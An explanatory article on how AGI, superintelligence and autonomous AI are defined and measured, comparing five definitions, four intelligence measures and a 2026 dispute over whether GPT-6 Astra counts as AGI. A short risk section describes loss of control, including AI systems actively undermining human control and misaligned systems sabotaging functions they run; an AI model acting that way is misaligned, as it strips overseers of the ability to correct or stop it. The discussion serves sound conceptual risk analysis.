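# What is meant by autonomous, self-improving AI, and how definitions of general intelligence shape arguments about risk

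## What do AGI, superintelligence and autonomous AI refer to?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks for which people use their intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or planning a route. For most of the field's history, nearly all AI was narrow, meaning that each program did one kind of task and was useless outside it. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, give chess, medical diagnosis and driving as examples, and acknowledge that some narrow programs perform extremely well. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. People disagree about how wide the range of tasks has to be, how well the system has to perform, and whether it must also work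 on its own.

These terms are sometimes used loosely. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Marine Corps University website, treats "superintelligence" and "AGI" as synonyms. President Donald Trump has relabelled all artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, compares this usage with the phrase's original meaning.

A model, the core of a modern AI system, is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the outputs are useful. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions. The same model can work as a chatbot that answers questions about a tax return or, with access to files and a web browser, as an agent that fills in the return and submits it. Human oversight, or supervision,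 is people's ability to see and understand what a system does, and to correct or stop it in time.

### Six properties

When people speak of an AI that learns, acts and improves itself without supervision, they are combining several properties that need not occur together. Six of them recur in the definitions:

- Generality is the breadth of tasks or environments in which a system performs well. Attempts to measure it disagree about which tasks belong in the count.
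- Performance level is how well a system does those tasks, usually in comparison with a percentile of people (better than half of adults, say, or better than 99% of skilled professionals).
- Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person directing or approving each one. "Autonomous AI" has no settled meaning beyond this. Writers use it for systems with a lot of autonomy, and they differ on how much is a lot.
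- Continual learning is the lasting acquisition of knowledge or skill after deployment, that is, after the developer has put the system into use.
- Self-improvement is work by an AI system that makes that system, or its successor, more capable. It is recursive when each improvement makes the next one easier to produce.
- Absence of oversight means that nobody can see what the system does, understand it, and correct or stop it in time.

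Autonomy and absence of oversight are different things, though they are easy to confuse. An agent that works on software through the night has a good deal of autonomy, but people still oversee it if a log records every step and an engineer can halt it at any moment. A program that recommends loans for a bank's staff to approve takes no action by itself, yet their oversight is close to worthless if they have no idea how it reaches its recommendations.

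A system can have one of these properties without the others. A pocket calculator, for example, has an extreme level of performance but none of the other properties. Pennachin and Goertzel remark that people cannot imitate a calculator without unreasonably long delays.

A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, is autonomous without having anything we would call intelligence. The Morris worm of 1988 could do almost nothing except spread, and it did not learn. Yet it spread across the early internet without effective oversight, since no person approved its steps and its author had no way to call it back.

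AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess from the rules alone. It played a huge number of games against itself, and the training procedure adjusted its neural network based on the results until it beat the strongest existing chess program. AlphaZero got better at chess without a human teacher, but the training procedure stayed as its designers had written it, and the program stopped learning when training ended.

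A 2023 chatbot had the breadth that the other three lacked. It could draft a contract, explain a poem and find a fault in a program. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind classed ChatGPT as "emerging AGI". But in its basic form, it did nothing until a user typed a message, and its model stayed the same between conversations until the company trained a new version.

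Evidence for one property is therefore weak evidence for the others. A high score on a broad exam does little to show whether a system can act alone for a week, and a system can escape its operators' control without being clever.

### Five definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom told TRT World that differences between definitions of AGI mattered little while AGI was far away, and that the details become relevant as it gets closer. Five definitions have been particularly influential, and each uses a different combination of the six properties.

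The oldest of these definitions comes from the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition sets the highest possible requirements for generality and performance. It does not require self-improvement, but Good argued that the ability would follow because designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones. This is the first step in his argument for an "intelligence explosion". He called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

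The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that quotations of the passage often drop this proviso. He also notes that Good did not assume people would know how to control the machine, since the machine would have to tell them. Good treated docility as a further condition rather than part of the definition, so a machine could be ultraintelligent whether or not it obeyed people.

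Gubrud (1997) made early use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper about weapons. The paper argued that manufacturing with molecule-sized machines, or full automation by AI, could set off an arms race that nobody could stabilise. By AGI, Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. They do not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. The condition about complexity and speed concerns the machinery more than what it achieves, and a fast, complex system could presumably still be stupid. The definition therefore depends mainly on the last condition, whether a system can replace people in tasks such as running a mine, piloting an aircraft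 or planning a battle.

Gubrud did not include autonomy in his definition, though a system that runs a mine in a manager's place must have considerable autonomy. He worried about a war machine that governments could order into action "without delay or resistance", rather than about machines rebelling. He wrote that systems of human-equivalent ability would probably take part in self-improvement, but he left this out of the definition too.

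Ten years later the computer scientists Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin adopted the term as the name for a research programme. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term became popular among researchers who thought projects such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had drawn the field away from its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone else's work. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) describe AGI, "loosely speaking", as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts. Such systems must also learn to solve problems that they had no information about when they were created.

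This definition includes autonomy and learning but deliberately omits a performance level. Goertzel and Pennachin reject the label "human-level intelligence" because people vary so much from task to task that they see no good way to apply the standard to a system built differently. In their opening chapter, they go further on autonomy and imagine a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. A library catalogue's description of their book adds "self-improving", which is not in the preface's definition. Goertzel, one of the term's main promoters, has not always included autonomy in it. The rough definition that he and Wang give in *Introduction*, which opens a later volume, says that AGI research concerns intelligence as a general-purpose capability that extends to fundamentally new areas, and it does not mention self-control.

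Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the word its standard meaning: an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* uses Albert Einstein to illustrate this kind of difference. Gubrud had already given reasons to expect the first two forms. He noted that electronic components pass signals about a million times faster than neurons, and that anyone who has an intelligent machine can make many copies of it and set them to work on a single problem.

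The three forms matter because each offers a different route to superintelligence. A large enough number of human-level systems might qualify as superintelligent if they worked together well enough, even if none were smarter than a person. None of the forms requires a system to have particular goals or to act without instructions.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gives the fifth definition in its 2018 Charter, where AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition explicitly requires autonomy and sets the performance level by comparison with people at work. The range of tasks is less clear. Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, so on a literal reading a system without a body might not qualify. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became clear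 how badly machines handle objects. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, follows that later usage. Its overview *AGI* reserves the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complex projects that take months.

OpenAI's wording has also varied. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, an OpenAI page about its mission, repeats the sentence about benefiting all of humanity but uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" in place of the Charter's phrase. This version omits the Charter's references to autonomy and work. A system that answers any question better than an expert, but only when asked, could meet this definition and fail the Charter's.

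The table shows which properties each of the five definitions requires. "Implied" marks a property that the definition does not name but that seems to follow from it.

| Definition | Generality | Performance level | Autonomy | Continual learning | Self-improvement | Absence of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | Far above the cleverest person | No | No | Implied, as an ability | No |
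| Gubrud, 1997 | Nearly all industrial and military operations | Human brain or better | Implied | Partly: must acquire knowledge, at no stated time | No | No |
| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | A variety of problems and contexts | None set | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Virtually all domains | Greatly above people | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | Above people | Yes | No | No | No |

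Some of these entries are debatable. If learning counts as an intellectual activity, then Good's machine must be better at it than any person, and by the same reasoning Bostrom's superintelligence would be able to design AI. But a machine that could redesign itself may never do so, because nobody asks it to or because its operators prevent it.

As the last column shows, none of the five definitions requires that a system operate without oversight or that it actually be improving itself. So no single definition describes an AI that learns, acts and improves itself without supervision. An argument that AGI will escape supervision needs further premises, because that conclusion does not follow from the meaning of the term.

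### Three kinds of risk

Writers on AI classify its risks in several ways. METR, for example, groups them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Asking where the harm starts is more useful for comparing definitions.

Misuse occurs when a person who intends harm causes it with the help of an AI system. For example, someone making a biological weapon might get expert guidance from the system.

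Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, constrain or stop an AI system. METR describes a range of cases, from "passive relinquishment of oversight" to systems that actively undermine human control.

Gradual loss of human influence happens when people and institutions hand over so much work and so many decisions to AI that their own wishes count for less. This can happen without any system resisting anyone. Gubrud's description of city populations left without work or prospects is an early version of this idea.

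These risks do not all depend on the same properties, and a warning can easily assume a property that the definition does not include. METR defines AGI by the work that it automates, then bases the severe risks on an "expert-level ability to pursue arbitrary goals, including malicious goals". This inference is partly fair, because a project that takes months requires a system to pursue a goal. That ability is enough for misuse, where a user supplies the goal, but loss of control also requires that the system behave in ways its operators did not intend and that they be unable or unwilling to correct it. METR adds part of this when it describes systems that run major corporate, military or government functions and could misuse that power for sabotage "if misaligned with human intent", meaning that their goals differ from those people intended. Misalignment is an additional premise, and the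 ability to automate expert work does not by itself imply it.

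## How is general intelligence defined and measured?

All five definitions above require generality, but none gives a way to measure it. Measuring it requires choosing tasks, deciding how much each one counts and defining a good result. Four proposals since 2007 make these choices very differently. They also differ on whether a system must learn, or act on its own, to score highly.

### Reward across all computable environments

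Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply to people, dogs, flies and computer programs. They condensed experts' definitions of human intelligence into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned this sentence into a formula.

An environment here is anything an agent can act on and get a response from, such as a game or a maze. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent isn't told the goal and has to work it out from the rewards, much as a dog learns a trick from treats. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a guessing game with two coins. In each round the agent guesses how many will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess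 one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
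- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every additional bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum of its weighted rewards.

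Because there are infinitely many environments, they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight based on Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is preferable. They point out that IQ tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people would answer 10, which is scored as correct, although a more complicated equation fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next number.

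Suppose, for example, that the sum covers only two environments, X and Y. Agent A is a specialist with an expected reward of 0.9 in X and 0 in Y. Agent B has an expected reward of 0.5 in each.

| Complexity | Weight of X | Weight of Y | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X has 2 bits, Y has 5 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.9 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.031 = 0.225 | 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.031 = 0.141 |
| X has 5 bits, Y has 2 | 0.031 | 0.25 | 0.9 × 0.031 + 0 × 0.25 = 0.028 | 0.5 × 0.031 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.141 |

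In the top row, A beats B despite failing completely in Y, because Y has very little weight. Specialists do much worse under the full measure, which includes infinitely many environments. Deep Blue played superb chess but could do nothing else, and chess has a small weight because it is fairly complex. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that only keeps statistics on which action followed which observation and how much reward it brought.

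The main objection to the measure, illustrated in the bottom row of the table, is that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter measure complexity on one idealised computer, the reference machine, but a different machine might have a short command for something that takes a long program on the first. If Y takes 2 bits to describe on another reference machine and X takes 5, A's score falls to 0.028 while B's stays at 0.141. By this measure, B is now five times as intelligent as A, although neither agent has changed.

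A theorem shows that the complexities two machines assign to the same thing can differ by at most the length of a program that translates between the machines. A few extra bits hardly matter for a file of a million bits, but Legg and Hutter's formula uses complexity as an exponent, so a difference of 3 bits changes the weight by a factor of eight. They conceded that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

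Eight years later, Hutter helped show how much the choice of reference machine can affect an agent's score. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) examined AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI gets the top score if it uses the same reference machine as the test. Leike and Hutter designed an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. They then chose a reference machine for the test that gives this environment nearly all the weight, and AIXI's score dropped to almost nothing. They also proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, gets close to the top score on some reference machine. They call the measure "entirely subjective".

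These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. A good account of which machines are natural could rule out the contrived ones, which would make the objection much weaker. Markus Müller tried to give such an account in 2010 but failed. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translation into some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard.

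Other critics object to giving simple environments more weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its results in the few environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

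Nobody can calculate the exact score of a real system either, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested testing an agent in a large random sample of environments and weighting each result by the length of the program. Legg and Veness (2011) took up that work in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition was not straightforward. The formula is better as a definition than as a test, and Legg and Hutter presented it as a definition.

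The definition involves only limited autonomy, since the agent picks every action but does not choose its goal. The definition also does not restrict what is inside the agent. Legg and Hutter allow it to be a person pressing buttons, so a program together with an employee who approves each of its moves would presumably count too. An agent that learns quickly collects more reward, but learning is not strictly necessary, because a gigantic table of memorised answers would score just as well if it led to the same actions. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care only about how well the agent performs.

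### Efficiency in learning new skills

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A program can reach any level at a board game this way and still be unable to cope with anything new.

François Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Measuring it requires knowing the scope of the tasks, the system's initial knowledge, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has met before. If two systems reach the same skill in the same unfamiliar task, the more intelligent one is the one that started with less knowledge and needed less practice.

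Chollet designed a test to go with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an easy task, each pair might show a shape and its mirror image. Chollet tried to limit the knowledge required to roughly what people are born with, so that a solver would gain little from having read large amounts of text.

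This test did not fully match the definition. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) notes that the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, ultimately score whether the output grid is correct. A correct grid does not show how much effort it took. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than a thousand. Under Chollet's definition, these systems should differ greatly in intelligence.

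The third version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), comes closer. It is a set of small interactive environments, similar to simple video games, in which the score depends on how many actions a system takes. The score for each completed level is the human baseline divided by the system's number of actions, squared. If the baseline is 20 actions and a system takes 40, its efficiency is one half and it scores 25%. Actions spent learning how the game works count the same as actions spent winning it.

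This is still only part of what Chollet's definition covers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score does not count computation inside the system, so a program can compute for an hour between two moves without losing points. The action count also leaves out practice during training. The tests use unfamiliar tasks to address this, which works only if developers do not train their models on very similar puzzles.

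Chollet's definition centers on learning, but the learning does not have to last. *PotARCin* (2026), which examines whether models can reuse the rules they find, explains that "skill acquisition" in ARC means working out a rule within one task. It does not mean continual learning, and a model could forget everything as soon as the task ended. The paper also notes that models have nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1, and asks whether a model that produces the right grid has acquired a skill it can apply to closely related problems.

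Chollet's definition does not include autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, finds that it applies whether or not a system sets its own goals. The newest test, ARC-AGI-3, does require some autonomy, though only within a game that someone else has set up. It gives no instructions, so the system must discover both what its actions do and what counts as winning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning and "goal acquisition" among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests.

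*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. The worry is fair, because the definition covers a scope of tasks and the test samples only a small part of it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

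### Percentiles of skilled adults

An employer who wants to know whether a system can do a job may not care how little practice it needed. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, focus again on what a system can do. All eight, including Legg, worked at Google DeepMind, and they first circulated the proposal in 2023.

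After reviewing nine earlier definitions, they set out six principles:

- A definition should concern capabilities, not the processes behind them, so an AGI need not be conscious or think as people do.
- It should include both generality and performance.
- It should cover cognitive and metacognitive tasks without requiring physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
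- It should ask what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, because legal or ethical concerns can keep a capable system out of use.
- The test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life, even when these are hard to score.
- It should describe levels on the path to AGI instead of a single finish line.

These principles lead to a grid with performance on one axis and generality on the other. Its examples date from 2023 or earlier, and Morris and colleagues call the placements approximate.

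| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None set | Calculator software | Services in which people do the work behind a computer interface |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Not yet achieved |
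| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every person | The protein-structure program AlphaFold, AlphaZero | Not yet achieved; this cell is superintelligence |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system that writes English is compared with people who are fluent and literate in English. To count as Competent AGI, a system must reach the 50th percentile in most cognitive tasks, and it may be much better in some of them. The models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming, but they were Emerging overall because most of their other abilities were below the Competent level.

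The calculator's entry fits the principles badly. A calculator beats every person at arithmetic, so by capability alone it belongs at Level 5 of the narrow column. Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0 because it is not AI, which is a judgement about how it works. This inconsistency matters little in practice, but it shows that a definition based on capability alone includes machines that nobody would call intelligent.

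The word "most" is a bigger problem, because the grid has exact cut-offs for performance but none for generality. Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks, and they hesitate to specify what share of them a system must pass, although they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. They do not propose a benchmark, but they envisage one to which testers keep adding tasks, since nobody can list everything that a general intelligence might do. Their approach works better for refuting a claim that a system is an AGI than for establishing it. If the system cannot adequately do something that people typically can, it is not an AGI at the claimed level, but showing that it is one would require the list of tasks that Morris and colleagues do not provide.

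Morris and colleagues argue that a system must be able to learn new skills to count as general, because developers cannot prepare it in advance for every possible use. Yet they classified ChatGPT as general in 2023, when its model did not change between conversations. The learning they require can therefore be temporary, such as picking up a pattern from a few examples in a user's message. They do not require autonomy, which they rate on a separate scale.

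### Ten cognitive abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as having at least the breadth and skill of a "well-educated adult" in cognitive tasks. It provides a fixed list of abilities and a fixed weight for each. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed from the results of many mental tests. The model has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

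*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces how the list came about. One standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, among them smell and touch, and built ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100% means AGI. *A Definition of AGI* gives these scores for two OpenAI models:

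| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

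GPT-5 received full marks in two domains and zero in another, a profile that Hendrycks and colleagues call "jagged". The zero was for long-term storage of new information, so a model with this score cannot remember next week what a user taught it today. The definition's website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% score dates from 2025 and is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

GPT-5 loses only 10 points for the zero, which several critics think is far too few. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing from one session to the next can be generally intelligent. He notes that such a system could still score 9 points for processing speed. In his view, current models fake lasting memory by taking in very long texts or looking things up in external storage.

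*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) questions the use of a simple average, or arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero if any score is zero. By that measure, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both have scored 0%, which would have hidden the progress between them. The better choice depends on the purpose. An arithmetic mean is suitable for tracking progress, and a geometric mean is better for checking whether a system has any crippling weakness.

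Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to leave out the body. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives half of its generality score to sensory and motor ability. A chatbot with perfect results in every cognitive domain and no body would score 50% on that scale, but could score 100% on the one from Hendrycks and colleagues. The difference comes from the weights, as it did between A and B in the example above.

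It is also uncertain whether tests designed for people work on machines. Legg and Hutter raised this problem in 2007 about an earlier plan to give robots standard intelligence tests. We can assume that a person who does well on such a test has more than a set of tricks for answering common IQ questions, but a computer program might have nothing else and be next to useless outside the test. Mitchell told Scientific American that exams such as the SAT or the bar exam cannot distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that has learned flexibly. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their tests for AI, which may reduce the problem, but a high score still needs to be supported by the system's performance outside the test.

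None of the ten domains concerns autonomy, so a system could score 100% while only ever answering questions. But AGI begins at 100%, and a system without long-term storage can score no more than 90%. This is the only one of the four definitions that strictly requires continual learning, meaning that a system retains what it learns.

### Is any intelligence general?

Some psychologists think all of this measures something that does not exist. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American. She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can interfere with each other. Young children's rapidly changing minds help them learn fast and flexibly but make them bad at long-term planning. She expects similar limits in machines and calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan".

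Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, disputes the evidence from intelligence tests. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to an underlying general factor. Lupyan thinks the tests reflect a culture's current values and conditions. Teenagers now pass calculus classes that would have been beyond people a few hundred years ago, but he does not conclude that they are more intelligent than the adults of the past. Legg and Hutter defend the tests and report a wide consensus that standard ones, properly used, all measure roughly the same thing.

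Lupyan's argument is a problem for any measure that refers to a "well-educated adult", because education changes from one century to the next. It is a weaker objection to measuring breadth. A decathlon total gives us some information about an athlete even if no single athletic faculty underlies the ten events, and the score of Hendrycks and colleagues can be informative in the same way. Gopnik's argument is harder to dismiss, because if abilities conflict, a system that is excellent at everything may be impossible, or may have to consist of specialised parts that take turns.

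Computer scientists have made the case against generality too. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), co-written by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, argues that people seem general only because they judge themselves by the tasks evolution prepared them for. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history. Writing a program that plays much better than he does is not particularly difficult, so the paper concludes that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is merely much less bad than the rest. Legg and Hutter had similarly suspected that people might not score very high on their measure, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the senses.

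Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that generality is a bad goal for engineers. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method works best for every problem. They add that a system with limited energy will do better by concentrating on a few tasks than by spreading its energy over infinitely many. They write that different AI systems should therefore handle tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

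This argument has two weaknesses. Legg and Hutter pointed out in 2007 that the theorem assumes all problems are equally likely, which their weighting does not. And how much a system with limited energy loses by covering many tasks depends on how much those tasks have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. They also describe large models that achieve breadth by sending each query to a specialised part of the network. They count this as support for specialisation, but someone who uses the whole system would have good reason to call it general.

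Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun on the social network X in December 2025. He wrote that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence as the ability to do well across all computable environments. Hassabis claimed only that a brain, given enough time, memory and data, can learn anything a computer can compute. In this sense, he wrote, brains are "in fact extremely general". Elon Musk agreed with him.

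Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people have limited time and memory. They doubt that the brain is as flexible in principle as Hassabis believes, but argue that even if it is, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They say we feel general because we cannot see our own blind spots.

Both sides have a point, but they are partly talking about different things. Hassabis describes what a brain could learn without limits, while his opponents describe what it can do within its actual limits. His standard is low in one respect, because any ordinary programmable computer with enough memory can also compute anything computable. His argument therefore depends on the brain's ability to learn, since a child, unlike a computer, doesn't need someone to write a program. The "tiny sliver" argument is also weakened by the fact that most problems in the vast space of possible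 problems have no pattern and no use, so people's inability to solve them is hardly a defect.

Goldfeder and colleagues recognise this in proposing their own goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. They define it as the ability to adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to adapt to tasks outside the human range that have "utility". They added the utility condition to exclude an infinite number of useless tasks, but they leave the meaning of utility open. They measure success by how quickly a system acquires new skills, which makes their proposal similar to Chollet's. Both require learning and do not mention autonomy. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence is also a higher standard than Competent AGI, which has to match only the median skilled adult in most tasks. A system that met it would be at least as powerful as the AGI they reject, so being told that it was not general would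 do little to reassure someone worried about what it could do.

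## Has AGI arrived, and when do forecasters expect it?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model that can operate ordinary software as an agent. At the launch Greg Brockman, the company's president, said of AGI, "I think we're there." People who agree about what Astra can do still disagree about that claim because they define AGI differently.

### OpenAI's claim

Brockman was giving a personal view. Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies as AGI. In TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*, he says more cautiously that it is "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era has begun.

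TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) cites the looser of OpenAI's two definitions, "generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans the definition refers to, what the system must be smarter at, and which tools and memory it may use. Until OpenAI answers those questions, no test result can show whether Brockman is right.

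The Charter's definition, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, is easier to check. In OpenAI's demonstration, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. OpenAI says Astra can also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. But companies choose their own demonstrations, which rarely show how often a system fails, and Axios cautions that Astra's reliability in real work is still unknown. Showing that Astra meets the Charter's definition would require comparing it with people across most paid work. Even then, Johnson points out that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society rewards, so the same system might qualify in one economy but not another.

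Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said it was "sort of" here. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales agreed that it is a marketing term, but told Information Age that it still matters to OpenAI because the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. That incentive is a good reason to look for evidence from outside the company.

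### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The best-known outside evidence comes from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports two scores for the model on the same set of unfamiliar games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. A model receives only what the harness sends with each request. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when a game runs long.

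Memory made a bigger difference than the amount of reasoning. With the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting. With the Provider Adapter, it never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning set to "none". This suggests that Astra could usually work out the rules of a game but had trouble keeping track of what it had worked out.

OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how keeping the reasoning and condensing the record tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The complaint has some merit if the aim is to compare machines with people, who remember their own reasoning between moves. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, and that comparing companies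 fairly requires a shared interface. ARC Prize also cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

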